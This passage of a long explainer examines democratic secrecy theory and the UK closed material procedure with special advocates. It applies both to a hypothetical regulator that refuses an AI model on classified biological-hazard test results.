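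A less demanding test is whether a policy *could* survive publicity. Under Kant's version, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a hypothetical test leaves room for actual secrecy. Sagar considers an extreme version in which officials take a lie-detector test to show that they sincerely believe the public would approve. But officials who are convinced they are right will nearly always pass. Thompson objected that people disagree too much about basic premises for anyone to work out what they would say. The policy therefore has to face real critics, which Gutmann and Thompson's conditions are meant to ensure.

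### How deep is the secret?

Gutmann and Thompson call a secret deep if citizens don't know it exists, and shallow if they know that officials are withholding something but not what it is. A person who knows there is a secret can at least decide whether to look for it. Gutmann and Thompson took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had used it for private dealings such as contracts.

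David Pozen, a legal scholar, turned the distinction into a scale. He measures a government secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. His example is a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers adds few people, but because they have a different job and different loyalties, they will probably point out that assassination is illegal and may take the matter to others. If the public learns of the plot only after the killing, the secret still counts as deep, because nobody outside could have influenced the decision.

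A public policy can contain a deep secret, one whose existence people don't suspect. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons and hiding the details, but they had no reason to suspect that it was carrying out radiation experiments on human subjects. Pozen argues that general rules give fair warning of the secrets people expect, such as the names of undercover agents, but little warning of others. Likewise, a rule that lets a regulator withhold "sensitive test results" might lead people to expect hidden test questions, but not a secret policy of testing one company's models more harshly than another's.

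By these measures, the US framework for reviewing AI models is a fairly shallow secret, but an undisclosed review of one company's model can be a very deep one. The depth matters because lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests work only for people who already know roughly what to ask for. Pozen therefore prefers rules that make agencies disclose information without being asked. Congress could require them to report what types of action they have taken, why, by what process and under what legal authority, without describing the contents. He also mentions that Swedish departments list their documents in an official register, so outsiders can see that a document exists even if they can't read it.

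Pozen says that the scale does not measure whether a secret is justified. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon builds on this point, arguing that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. The June order was a shallow secret from its first evening. Millions of users knew that the government had restricted the models and claimed a security reason, but they couldn't tell whether it was right.

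### A public rule and hidden facts

The hardest objection to Thompson is that a public rule doesn't let people check whether it was applied correctly in a particular case. Suppose a legislature passes a good law that allows the regulator to refuse a model that gives materially useful help with biological weapons, and to withhold the test if publishing it would give readers the same help. Everybody can read the law and most people approve of it. The developer still can't tell whether its own model met the description, or whether an inexperienced grader marked a textbook answer as dangerous, because the evidence is in the closed material.

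Sagar reports that Thompson himself accepted that it is hard to determine objectively whether a specific case falls under a general rule, and that there is "no substitute for the consideration of particulars". Sagar adds that officials can set aside even a clear rule by claiming an emergency, and the officials who hold the intelligence also say whether there is one.

Citizens can't consistently dismiss everything they can't check, because the public allowed secrecy on the grounds that some important information had to stay hidden. Sagar discusses a claim by Alberto Gonzales, then US attorney general, that warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful in preventing terrorist attacks, though the examples were too secret to give. Sagar concludes that citizens need either the evidence itself or grounds for confidence that officials have withheld it fairly.

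Sagar also doubts that Gutmann and Thompson's conditions would get much explanation out of governments. Explaining why something is secret can itself do damage, and because the government estimates that damage, it can excuse itself from explaining or explain only in very general terms. For half a century before Sagar wrote, officials had resisted publishing even a total for US intelligence spending. William Colby, a former intelligence chief, told Congress that a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, which would soon expose the details. An AI regulator could make the same argument against publishing a single danger score.

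The California supply-chain case lends the objection some support, because the statute and the Pentagon's finding were public and the mistake was in the reasoning that connected them. Thompson's argument seems to show that a democracy may keep some hazard information secret, but it doesn't show that a given decision based on such information is sound, which somebody has to determine by examining the details of that decision.

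### Who oversees the overseers?

Sagar thinks the obvious solution, letting a judge or a legislative committee see the material on everyone else's behalf, doesn't solve the problem. People distrusted the officials for working in secret, and the overseers work in secret too. The Claremont Review of Books quotes the same argument from his later book, that overseers become objects of suspicion because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view".

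Some of his evidence concerns ordinary weaknesses that better institutions might fix. Overseers see only what the executive shows them. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the warrantless surveillance programme from the press, and one of them, Ron Wyden, complained, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Judges can demand to see classified records in freedom-of-information cases, but they usually defer to the agency's prediction of harm.

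Sagar's deeper argument would apply even to overseers with full access and ample expertise. Alexander Hamilton defended legislatures as a safeguard because at least one honest member would notice a conspiracy and tell the voters. A secret committee can't let its members do that, since its purpose is to keep the information from the public. It has to settle disagreements by a rule such as majority vote. A majority from the president's party may cover up an abuse, and one from the other party may leak or withhold information for its own advantage. Sagar argues that the public can't know when such committees succeed, and so has no good reason to trust them. He thinks an independent regulator would have the same problem, because nobody could check its independence.

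Publishing the reasons later doesn't solve the problem either. Jeremy Bentham thought officials could answer for their secrets once publication had become harmless. But the executive decides when publication is harmless, and a later government may have its own reasons for delay. Some hazard information may never become safe to publish. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous could be as useful to an attacker in thirty years as it is today, and easier to carry out.

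The remaining option is leaks, which Sagar thinks democracies rely on in practice. Newspapers revealed the surveillance programme and the CIA's secret prisoner transfers without the help of any official procedure. Leaking works because it doesn't depend on the good faith of the people it exposes. But a government can't legalise it without authorising some officials to publish what it has authorised others to classify. Readers can't check an anonymous source, and nobody elected the reporter or the leaker to decide what risks other people should run. Openly blowing the whistle is easier to defend, but it can end people's careers. Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) returns to whether to condone such disclosures, and Noden (2016), in *Politics*, reports Sagar's view that a leak is justified only if it meets certain threshold conditions.

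Leaks seem an even worse remedy when the secret is hazard information. When a leaker exposes an illegal surveillance programme, the programme is itself the abuse. But someone who publishes a model's dangerous biological answers to prove that the regulator overreacted may be wrong, and can't take the answers back. Leaks about how officials behaved are much safer. For example, a tester could, without repeating anything the model wrote, reveal that the regulator had tested an outdated version of it.

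### Replies to Sagar

Pozen's article partly answers Sagar, although it doesn't address him directly. Pozen argues that the differences among the people who share a secret matter most, and that there need not be many of these people. Congress has members from rival parties with a direct connection to voters, and departments within the executive have different duties and habits. He suggests that judges give more weight to a claim of secrecy when more departments have examined it. By that standard, the June order deserved little deference, because Commerce issued it without review by other agencies.

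Diversity among people who may not speak publicly can make abuse harder, because more people with conflicting interests would have to go along with it. Sagar could answer that the public can see no more of what ten such people do than of what one does, and he is right that diversity can't prove to outsiders that a decision was sound. But people accept similar assurances without proof elsewhere. Few passengers can check an aircraft inspection, but they have some reason to trust it more if the inspector doesn't work for the airline.

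Sagar similarly accepts that a competitive press may be able to police itself. His example is Judith Miller of *The New York Times*, who relied on anonymous sources for reports about Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war. Other journalists later exposed her use of those sources. Rival overseers could also police one another if they were free to criticise one another in public. They can't discuss the secret, but they can often say that an agency refused them a document, that they voted three to two, or that they asked for a second test and didn't get one. A secret committee that is allowed to publish facts like these is more open to outside scrutiny than the one Sagar describes.

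Another reply depends on who is asking for the reasons. Sagar writes about citizens in general, who know only what officials tell them about a secret war. The developer in the invented case built the model and has tested it. If the regulator discloses that the model gave dangerous answers about one broad class of pathogens with its filters on, the developer can run its own tests and respond with the results. Because it can check part of the work, it doesn't have to trust an overseer completely. This reply doesn't help a customer who has never seen inside the model, and it works only if the regulator discloses enough for the developer to know what to test.

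None of these replies removes the regress completely, because at some point an outsider has to rely on someone whose work is partly hidden. But they make that reliance more reasonable and give some idea of what to look for in security-cleared advocates and oversight bodies.

### Authority and the right to know

The arguments so far assume that a decision needs good reasons to be legitimate. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay by the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, starts from the idea that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that a command binds people because of who issued it and not because of its merits. For example, a driver has to obey a speed limit even if she thinks it is too low. If so, a decision can bind people who have not judged its content, and secrecy need not take away its authority.

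This helps to explain why the developer should keep its model off the market while the refusal stands, even if it doesn't know what the test found. It is less helpful for deciding whether the refusal should stand. A regulator has authority only within its legal powers, which may depend on the facts. If the law allows it to refuse only models that give dangerous help, a refusal based on a botched test may exceed its powers, and no one can tell whether it does without seeing the closed material.

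Mokrosinska also examines the claim that people have a right to know what their government knows. She quotes international free-expression officials who call access to information held by public authorities a fundamental human right, but she defends a narrower right of the kind that freedom-of-information laws already grant. Even so, a government can owe one person a reason that it doesn't owe the public. US prosecutors must give a criminal defendant evidence that might clear him, even if he has no way of knowing it exists. Pozen cites this rule as a duty between two parties, one of which happens to be the state. The developer can make this kind of claim because the regulator has acted against that developer in particular.

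Pozen observes that in law and democratic theory a government owes foreigners less information than it owes its own citizens, even when the decision affects the foreigners more. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals, so the people it named had the weakest claim to an explanation. Under Pettit's idea of domination, this seems unfair to them, but his remedy of shared control doesn't cover people outside the state.

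### Tests for an institution

A government can therefore owe reasons that it may not publish. It owes the affected party as much of them as it can safely disclose, and it owes the rest to somebody who can act on them. The arguments above yield seven tests of whether an institution meets both obligations.

| Test | What the institution must be able to show | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Before the decision, anyone could read what may be secret, who decides and what standard applies | Gutmann and Thompson |
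| Known secret | The affected party knows that the decision rests on withheld material, and what kind | Pozen |
| Answerable grounds | The party has been told enough to name evidence that would prove the decision wrong | Pettit's basis |
| Separate forum | Someone other than the decision-maker can see the material and reverse the decision while that still matters | Pettit's channel and forum |
| Checked facts | Competent people with different interests from the decision-maker's have compared the hidden facts with the rule | The objection to Thompson |
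| Visible oversight | Overseers may publish their disagreements, and any refusal to give them material | Sagar's regress |
| End date | Someone other than the original decision-maker regularly reviews the secrecy and releases what has become safe | Gutmann and Thompson; Sagar on delay |

An institution can pass some of these tests easily and still treat people badly. For example, a regulator can publish a good rule, but without a separate forum it can apply that rule however it likes. A strong result on either the answerable-grounds test or the checked-facts test can partly make up for a weak result on the other. If the developer can learn very little, the people who check the facts on its behalf need more independence, expertise and time with the model.

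The June order did best on the test of a known secret, largely because Anthropic announced it. The order came closer to giving grounds the company could answer once Anthropic had seen the Amazon report. It had essentially no separate forum, and the only factual check Kessler cited came from inside Commerce.

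## How does a closed material procedure work?

Nobody outside the government who could have reversed the June order ever examined the evidence for it. British courts can examine such evidence through a closed material procedure, even when ministers refuse to show it to the other side. The judge relies on this evidence, called closed material, in the absence of the affected party and its lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests in the closed hearings but is not that party's lawyer.

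A 1997 law introduced special advocates to Britain for appeals against deportation on security grounds. Sections 6 to 11 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013* extended the closed material procedure to civil cases generally, because the older way of protecting secrets kept them out of the trial altogether.

### Evidence that neither side can use

Under the older method, public interest immunity, a minister or the police ask a court to exclude relevant evidence because disclosing it would harm the public. Tomkins (2014) sets out the stages in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*. The public body checks that the evidence is relevant and that disclosure carries a real risk of serious harm. It then weighs that harm against the damage to justice from withholding the evidence. If the body favours secrecy, it certifies this to the court, where a judge can read the evidence privately, weigh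 the two interests again and make the final decision.

If the claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence. In the invented case, the regulator would have to defend its refusal without the test that led to it, and might lose even if the test was sound. If the file contained a note recording that the testers had used an outdated version of the model, the developer could not rely on it.

Sometimes so little evidence remains that a court won't try the case. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a police informer sued for payment he said the police owed him. The Court of Appeal threw out the claim because a fair trial would have required the police to disclose information that had to stay confidential.

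Former detainees, some of them held at Guantánamo Bay, accused the Security Service and other state bodies of complicity in their mistreatment. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), officials had perhaps 250,000 relevant documents and might have to consider immunity for 140,000 of them, which could take three years. To avoid these problems, the government proposed to file a secret defence, with special advocates representing the claimants in closed hearings.

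The claims settled on confidential terms, but the court still ruled on the proposal. According to its summary of *Al Rawi* (2011), the justices unanimously held that judges could not, on their own authority, replace public interest immunity with a closed procedure. Four of them also held that judges could not add a closed procedure after the immunity process had finished. Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, reasoned that a party has a right to know the case against it and to answer the evidence. Immunity respects that right because neither side can use evidence the court excludes. A closed procedure lets one side win with evidence the other has never seen, and special advocates can reduce this unfairness but not cure it. Parliament would have to make any such change.

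Lord Mance, with Lady Hale agreeing, would have allowed a closed procedure if the claimant consented so that his claim would not be struck out. This exception seems reasonable, since a claimant in the informer's position might well prefer a partly secret trial to none.

Ministers took the matter to Parliament, which passed the Act in April 2013 after 18 months of debate. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, ministers complained that they had to pay to settle claims they might have defeated, which left the public with no finding on serious allegations. They presented the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all".

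Immunity gives the government a reason to disclose what it safely can, because it cannot use the evidence it withholds. The ministers' argument leaves out this advantage. Under a closed procedure, the government can keep the evidence secret and still use it to win.

### Asking for a declaration

Suppose the invented regulator is part of a British government department, and the developer asks the High Court to review the refusal. The Act creates no new right to sue, so the developer needs an ordinary legal ground, such as a claim that the regulator made a serious error of fact. At this stage the developer knows only that a classified test found dangerous biological help.

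The government's first formal reply may add little. In *R (Sarkandi & Others) v Secretary of State* (Court of Appeal, 2015), five Iranians challenged a British proposal to put them on an EU sanctions list over Iran's nuclear programme. The part of the proposal they could see described Ahmad Sarkandi as the financial director of an Iranian shipping line. He replied that he had been a senior finance manager, never a financial director, and had retired before the EU listed him. The minister answered that his inquiries "amply supported" the facts, but that he could give no further details unless the court allowed a closed procedure.

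That permission takes the form of a declaration. Under the court rules published by the Ministry of Justice, the applicant must give the court and the other parties at least 14 days' notice. The court can pause the case in the meantime, which hurts the developer by keeping its model off the market. The minister must first have considered claiming public interest immunity, and must explain why he did not. But according to WLR Daily's *CF v Security Service and others* (2013), a court can make the declaration before anyone has made or decided an immunity claim.

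The judge may grant the declaration on two conditions:

- A party would have to disclose sensitive material in the case, or would have to if it could not claim immunity or simply choose not to rely on the material.
- The declaration is "in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice".

Only some of the material has to meet these conditions. The Act's explanatory notes call the declaration an "in principle" decision because the judge rules later on which documents stay closed.

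Sensitive material means only material whose disclosure would damage national security. Questions and answers that could help someone make a biological weapon would almost certainly count. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards that is useful mainly for fraud might not, although it is also hazard information. In certain kinds of judicial review, judges have some power to protect material that falls outside the definition. Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* describes a case in which the court made a declaration for national security material and also used its inherent power to protect material that was sensitive for other reasons.

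The government's chief legal adviser, the Attorney General, can appoint a special advocate as soon as the minister decides to apply for a declaration, so that the advocate can oppose it. For example, if the developer mainly argues that the law gives the regulator no power over models of this kind, the advocate can say that the court doesn't need the test results to decide the case. To show how much the closed material matters, the judge may order the government to draft a secret defence, which the advocate sees but the developer doesn't. The developer may learn from the minister's formal notice of the outcome only whether the court granted the declaration.

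### The last free conversation

The Attorney General chooses the special advocate from a list of cleared lawyers, which had 54 names when Tomkins wrote. Under the Act, the advocate is "not responsible" to the excluded party. The Court of Appeal said in *Al Rawi* (2010) that the advocate protects that party's interests but does not act for it and normally can't take its instructions.

The developer and the advocate may talk freely until the government serves sensitive material on the advocate, which may happen as early as the dispute over the declaration. The developer has to guess what the secret file will make important, so before then it should explain everything that might matter: which versions of the model it gave the regulator, how its filters work, what its own biology tests found, and how an inexperienced grader might mistake harmless answers for dangerous ones.

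The government then gives the court and the advocate the closed material, with its reasons for withholding it. From then on, the advocate may not discuss the case with the developer without the government's agreement or the court's permission. The developer may still write to the advocate through its lawyers, but the advocate can only acknowledge receipt.

Suppose the file shows that the regulator tested a version called "build 14". The developer's engineers could quickly say whether they had ever meant to release it. To ask them, the advocate must submit the question to the court, which must show it to the government. The government can object, for example on the ground that the question itself reveals a secret. Even if it doesn't object, it has learned which weakness the advocate has noticed.

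Advocates may also ask permission to consult someone else, such as a cleared biologist, and the rules allow them to call evidence in closed hearings. Tomkins reports that this rarely helps. Martin Chamberlain, then an experienced special advocate and now a High Court judge, wrote in 2009 that advocates could not in practice produce evidence to rebut closed allegations. In the invented case, a lawyer without scientific help would struggle to show that an expert marked the model's answers wrongly.

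Special advocates also cannot freely use what they learned in earlier cases. In January 2026, government lawyers entered a special advocate's office and took closed documents from her safe, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*. She had received the documents in one case and used them successfully in closed hearings in another. In June, Chamberlain held that the ordinary disclosure rules bind special advocates too. Under those rules, a party can generally use documents only in the case in which it received them, unless the court gives permission or the other side agrees. A lawyer who found a flaw in the regulator's test while representing one developer might therefore need permission to raise it when representing another.

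### Arguing about what can be opened

The special advocate's first task after reading the file is to get as much of it as possible disclosed to the developer. The advocate and the government list the points on which they disagree, and the judge hears arguments on those points without the developer present. The judge must let the government withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security, however useful it would be to the developer. Under public interest immunity, the judge could weigh that damage against the material's usefulness to the developer.

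The advocate can therefore succeed only by showing that disclosure would do no such damage. Tomkins says advocates find this difficult unless a web search shows that the same information is already public. In the invented case, the advocate might discover that some of the regulator's "secret" questions came from a published set. That would help the advocate get those questions disclosed, but probably not the model's answers.

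The judge must consider ordering a gist of any material that stays closed. The gist might give the developer enough information to run similar tests and submit the results to the court openly. The Act sets no minimum for what a gist must contain, although human rights law sometimes does.

If the judge orders the government to disclose the material or provide a gist of it, the government can still refuse, though this may weaken its case. The judge may then stop it from relying on the material or, if the material would have helped the developer, make it drop the point or concede something.

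Once the judge has decided what stays closed, the advocate has 28 days to file additional grounds of challenge based on the secret file. For example, if the developer argued only that the test must have been wrong, the advocate can add that two of the three graders disagreed with the result. These grounds mustn't contradict the developer's own, so the advocate can't abandon a bad argument that the developer made without knowing the facts. After disclosure is complete, the court must review the declaration and revoke it if it no longer serves the fair and effective administration of justice.

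### Two hearings and two judgments

The trial has an open part and a closed part. In the open part, the developer argues about the regulator's legal powers, presents its own tests and questions any witness who appears there. In the closed part, the special advocate can cross-examine the regulator's scientist about how the testers ran and scored the test. The developer doesn't learn what the scientist said unless the court provides a summary.

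The judge then writes an open judgment and, if it can't safely include all the reasons, a closed one for the government and the special advocate. Before the developer receives the result or the open reasons, the government has five days to object that the text would reveal something damaging.

The open judgment might say only that the closed evidence justified the refusal. The developer would know that an independent judge had read the test and that the advocate had challenged it. It wouldn't know whether the advocate had asked about build 14, or what to change before submitting its next model. If it won, it might not know which mistake the regulator had made.

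### How often courts use it

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) gives the latest official figures, which cover the year to June 24, 2025. The ministry published the previous year's report in February 2026, four months before this one.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for a declaration | 38 | 13 |
| Declarations made | 28 | 16 |
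| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Closed final judgments on the substance of a case | 2 | 5 |
| Open final judgments on the substance of a case | 3 | 6 |

Declarations can outnumber applications because courts sometimes rule on applications from earlier years. One type of dispute also has a large effect on the totals, since 11 of the 13 applications in the latest year came from cases about the resettlement of Afghans in Britain. The figures leave out closed hearings under other laws, so they understate how often British courts hear secret evidence. In 2010, before the Act existed, a parliamentary committee counted 21 contexts for special advocates.

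The government makes most applications, but the other side can apply too. In 2021, a claimant's solicitor obtained a declaration in a case about alleged weapons smuggling to loyalists in Northern Ireland. A claimant who suspects the secret file supports the claim may prefer a closed hearing to an immunity ruling that would exclude the file from the case.

The cases most like the invented developer's are company challenges to orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo business deals on security grounds. The first step can be quick. In FTDI Holding's case, the court made a declaration four days after the government applied in December 2024. The rest can take much longer. In a challenge by the investment firm LetterOne, the court gave its open and closed judgments in November 2024, 19 months after the government applied. After that long, an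 AI developer's refused model would probably be out of date.

### Canada's advocates and American judges

Canada uses special advocates when its government tries to deport a non-citizen using secret security evidence. Two ministers sign a security certificate against the person, and a Federal Court judge decides whether it is reasonable. Until 2007 the judge read the secret evidence without any opposing lawyer. The Supreme Court of Canada then held in *Charkaoui* that this was unconstitutional, and Parliament added special advocates the following year.

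Canadian special advocates do much the same job as British ones, challenging both the secrecy of the evidence and its reliability. But a judge, not a government minister, appoints them, and must give particular weight to the affected person's preference. Canadian advocates also need permission to discuss the case after seeing the secret file. In *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to grant permission generously and to refuse only if the government shows a real, not speculative, risk of harmful disclosure. Under that test, an advocate would have a good chance of being allowed to ask about build 14, as long as the name revealed nothing secret. The invented developer couldn't use this system, though, because it applies to immigration cases.

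The United States has no general equivalent of the closed material procedure. Its state secrets privilege removes evidence from a case, as public interest immunity does, and American courts have often ended the case as a result. In *El-Masri* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim by a German citizen who said the CIA had abducted him and had him tortured. Tomkins thinks British and European courts would probably have let several such claims go further.

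Some American statutes instead let a judge read the secret evidence alone. Under the main economic sanctions law, for example, the government may give a court the classified basis for a decision without showing it to the sanctioned person or company. The judge can then rule on the real reasons, but no lawyer for the other side can challenge them. If the regulator's scientist had confused two versions of a model, the judge would have to notice the error without help.

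Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps and other spying inside the United States, has been able to get such help by appointing cleared outside advisers. It must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. Most are lawyers who argue for privacy and civil liberties, but the court may also appoint someone for technical expertise. The advisers assist the judges and do not represent the target of the surveillance, who usually doesn't know the case exists. A biologist in that role could examine the regulator's test more competently than most special advocates could, but would have no duty to the developer.

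## Where have special advocates and closed hearings failed?

The special advocate in the invented developer's case would have to challenge a scientific test without asking the developer about it, and probably without a scientist's help. Special advocates have complained about both problems for years, as well as about late papers, poor support and secret judgments they can't find. The fullest account is Sir Duncan Ouseley's 2022 review for the Ministry of Justice. He concluded that closed hearings were doing what Parliament had intended, but that special advocates lacked much of what they needed to make the hearings fair.

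### What Ouseley examined

The government asked Ouseley, who had presided over the tribunal for secret immigration appeals, to study how courts had used the Justice and Security Act from June 2013 to June 2018. He was not to reconsider whether Parliament should have passed it. He read open and closed judgments, and worked from a list of about 55 cases compiled mostly by the special advocates. He also received 18 responses to his call for written evidence.

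The special advocates' joint submission is the best first-hand evidence, because the advocates had read the closed files. But they couldn't describe those files in public, and they were also asking for more resources for themselves. The government, usually the defendant in these cases, sent its own submission. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), the special advocates received a copy in confidence in July 2021 and repeatedly asked for it to be published. By December the government still hadn't published it, though nobody had suggested that it contained anything sensitive.

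Most of the judges who responded thought it inappropriate to comment. Ouseley invited the excluded parties' ordinary lawyers in England and Wales to respond, but none did. On costs and legal aid, he took their silence as a sign that the problems were not serious. That inference seems weak, since people shut out of a hearing may not know what went wrong in it. He also dismissed one organisation's criticism of the judges as "second hand, impressionistic and tentative". That description may be fair, but outsiders can hardly form any other kind of view of a closed hearing.

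Ouseley sided with the government on the main issue. He thought that in almost all the cases with a closed procedure, the claim could not otherwise have gone ahead, or the government would have settled because it couldn't use its evidence. The special advocates told him that closed hearings cannot be fair and are at best less unfair than the alternatives. He did agree with many of their practical complaints, and made 20 recommendations. Ministers answered these one by one in the UK Government's *Closed material procedure* (2024).

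### Poor support and lost judgments

A small government-funded office supports special advocates with lawyers, administrators and secure rooms. The advocates told Ouseley that by October 2015 its shortages were severe enough to affect professional standards. Support improved for 18 months from May 2016, worsened again, and then recovered after June 2018. Training almost stopped during the five years he reviewed, so new advocates had to learn on the job. Ministers had promised better support and more training while Parliament was debating the Act.

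Conditions were worse in Northern Ireland, where many claims arise from the decades of conflict known as the Troubles. Advocates had no dedicated room in Belfast for closed material, so they had to make appointments at premises belonging to bodies such as the police and the Ministry of Defence, which are often the defendants. The UK Government replied that it had begun looking for an office in Belfast and was discussing what more training would require, but it gave no date or budget for either.

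In 2012 and 2013 ministers assured Parliament that special advocates could search a database of summaries of closed judgments. A first version reached the special advocates' office in November 2012, and officials agreed a protocol for it by mid-2013. The government told Ouseley that it didn't know what had happened after that. Senior judges later set up a library at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, but it held paper copies of the judgments with no searchable index. Ouseley found that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

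If a judge had ruled in an earlier closed case that the number of people who marked a test is not a secret, the invented developer's advocate could use that ruling to get the same fact disclosed, but only if the advocate knew of it. The government is a party to nearly all these cases, so its lawyers probably remember more of them between them than the advocates do. Ouseley doubted that the government had gained much from the lack of a database, because its lawyers also relied on memory and few closed judgments contained general principles. Ministers have agreed to build two databases, one of summaries and one of full judgments, for use in the advocates' secure offices, but warned that this would take some time.

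Outsiders would still be unable to read the judgments. Some people who gave evidence wanted judges to review the judgments about every ten years and publish whatever had become harmless. Ouseley opposed this, partly because losing parties might try to reopen their cases. But later publication might be the developer's only way to discover that the regulator's test was badly flawed, which would be a good reason to reopen the case.

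### Late papers and long cases

Special advocates said that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave advocates to suggest which parts could be released. This takes time. Worse, if the regulator discloses the name of the tested model late, the developer can no longer talk freely with the advocate by the time it learns the name.

The complaint has some support from outside the profession. In the Iranian sanctions case, the Court of Appeal noted that late service of closed material was a common problem and made the special advocate's work harder. The government in turn accused advocates of using requests to contact their clients as a way to force the disclosure of closed material, which officials then had to spend time checking. Ouseley said he couldn't decide who was at fault. He recommended official court guidance pressing the government to disclose what it could as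 early as possible, and ministers agreed to work on it.

The cases also take a long time. In one, Afghans who said they had been secret informants for Britain sued over its treatment of them. The government applied for a closed procedure in June 2015, and the court held five rounds of disclosure hearings before the main hearing in October 2018. The parties were still sending in written evidence in May 2019, and the claimants eventually lost. Special advocates said the government rarely has a reason to hurry and sometimes asks for more than a year to disclose documents in the largest cases.

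Ouseley thought much of the delay was unavoidable, given the double hearings and judgments and the small number of court staff with security clearance. He asked for changes to the Northern Ireland rules to be considered because some claimants were elderly and might die before their cases ended. The UK Government declined, saying that new rules would make little difference to already complex cases, but reported that courts in Northern Ireland now had enough cleared staff.

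### Messages that pass through the other side

The ban on discussing the case after seeing closed material covers even routine procedural matters. The special advocates called this unnecessary. In 2012 a minister promised that officials would try to clear routine requests within 24 hours, but the advocates said clearance often came too late to be useful.

They also told Ouseley that the government was more willing to block a message that was optimistic about the claimant's chances than one that was pessimistic. There may be a security reason for this, since an advocate's optimism may reveal that the secret file is weak, but pessimism may also reveal that it is strong. If officials do treat the two differently, claimants will mainly hear advice that encourages them to give up or settle for less.

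Advocates and government lawyers had already found two informal ways to make communication easier. They could agree on a message without asking a judge, and a government team separate from the one fighting the case could clear confidential messages. Ouseley wanted both in the court rules. The government accepted this but preferred to put the details of the confidential channel in guidance.

The UK Government refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks, where only the government's lawyers know how strong the closed evidence is. Ouseley considered this potentially unfair and suggested that an advocate could attend and tell the government's team in private if it was overstating its case. The government replied that such talks generally concern open matters such as the amount of damages, and that an advocate might accidentally reveal secret information. The second point has some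 force, but the first overlooks that the government can decide what to offer after reading the whole file, even if nobody mentions the file during the talks.

### No expert in the closed hearing

Special advocates told Ouseley that their power to call evidence was largely illusory. He found that they had called expert witnesses in only one set of claims, brought by the Afghans who said they had been informants. He knew of no case in which an ordinary witness had given evidence for a claimant in a closed hearing. An advocate who can't tell people what the government alleges will struggle to find witnesses who could contradict it.

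The advocates also wanted to be able to instruct experts who would work only from open material. Ouseley saw no need for this, since the advocate could pass the idea to the claimant's ordinary lawyers, who could hire the expert themselves. That route would help the developer if the regulator had published its testing method, but not if the mistake was in the secret answers or in how someone had marked them. Ouseley made no recommendation about experts, and the government's response proposed no change.

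In many of the cases Ouseley reviewed, the closed evidence was about people, such as whether a man was a violent extremist or planned to fight in Syria. A lawyer can test much of this evidence without specialist help, since an informer may have a grudge, or two reports may place the man in different cities on the same day. According to Ouseley, judges can often assess reliability from contradictions, improbabilities and comparison with documents, and a good barrister looks for these in any case.

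A report on a model's biological abilities can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose the testers asked the model each question 100 times and recorded a failure if even one answer was dangerous. This method may overstate the danger if a user couldn't pick out the one dangerous answer from the 99 useless ones. Or suppose an answer looks like a complete method but leaves out the step that makes it work. A barrister would probably miss both problems, and would not know what to ask next if the regulator's scientist gave an evasive reply.

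Technical help also matters more in a dispute over a model than in one over a conversation between two suspects, because experts can repeat a test but not a conversation. A cleared specialist with the same model and questions could rerun the test, switch the safeguards on, or see how well people do with only a search engine. Anthropic's main reply to the June order was an experiment of this kind, which gave the same task to weaker models. If only a special advocate had seen the Amazon report, the advocate would have needed someone else to run that comparison.

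An advocate without an expert may also concede too much. In one passport case, the special advocate accepted that there was no proper argument that the closed evidence was too weak to justify the minister's suspicion. That was probably a candid and correct judgement about evidence that an experienced lawyer could assess. But a lawyer reading a long technical report full of scores might make the same concession just because the report looks thorough, and the developer couldn't object without knowing what the report said.

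Government vetting also makes it harder for special advocates to build up expertise. Before appointing an advocate, the government carries out a "taint check" to see whether their earlier closed cases create a risk of revealing secrets to the new client. Advocates said that the checks can take weeks and seem inconsistent, and that the government gives them no reasons. Ouseley accepted the need for some checks but not for one before every appointment. The UK Government insisted on checking everyone, even first-time advocates, and said that it already gave reasons. In a new field with few cases, a lawyer who had learned about model testing in one closed case would be among the most likely to fail the check for the next.

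### The advocates who refused new cases

In 2024, 25 special advocates refused to take new appointments. The list had 54 names when Tomkins described it a decade earlier, so if it was still about that long, nearly half of them refused.

By then the review was years late. The Act required one as soon as reasonably practicable after June 2018, but the government appointed Ouseley only in February 2021. He submitted his report at the end of that year, and the ministry took most of another year to publish it. The government responded on May 29, 2024, the last day before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The next day Angus McCullough (2024), a leading special advocate, wrote in *Washed-up* of his "profound disappointment". He complained that ministers had rejected important recommendations, accepted others without committing to dates or concrete steps, and ignored the advocates' repeated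 offers to help. He said he would return to the role only when the government had carried out Ouseley's recommendations.

A boycott like this can hurt the people special advocates are meant to help, who may have to wait longer or accept a less experienced advocate. But special advocates can't prove their point by describing what happened in a closed hearing, so refusing to work is one of the few ways they can show the public how serious they think the problem is.

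Some of the promised rule changes had taken effect by 2026, including those on draft secret defences, special advocates' own grounds of challenge, and messages agreed without a judge. These changes cost little, and the first two should help advocates focus their arguments.

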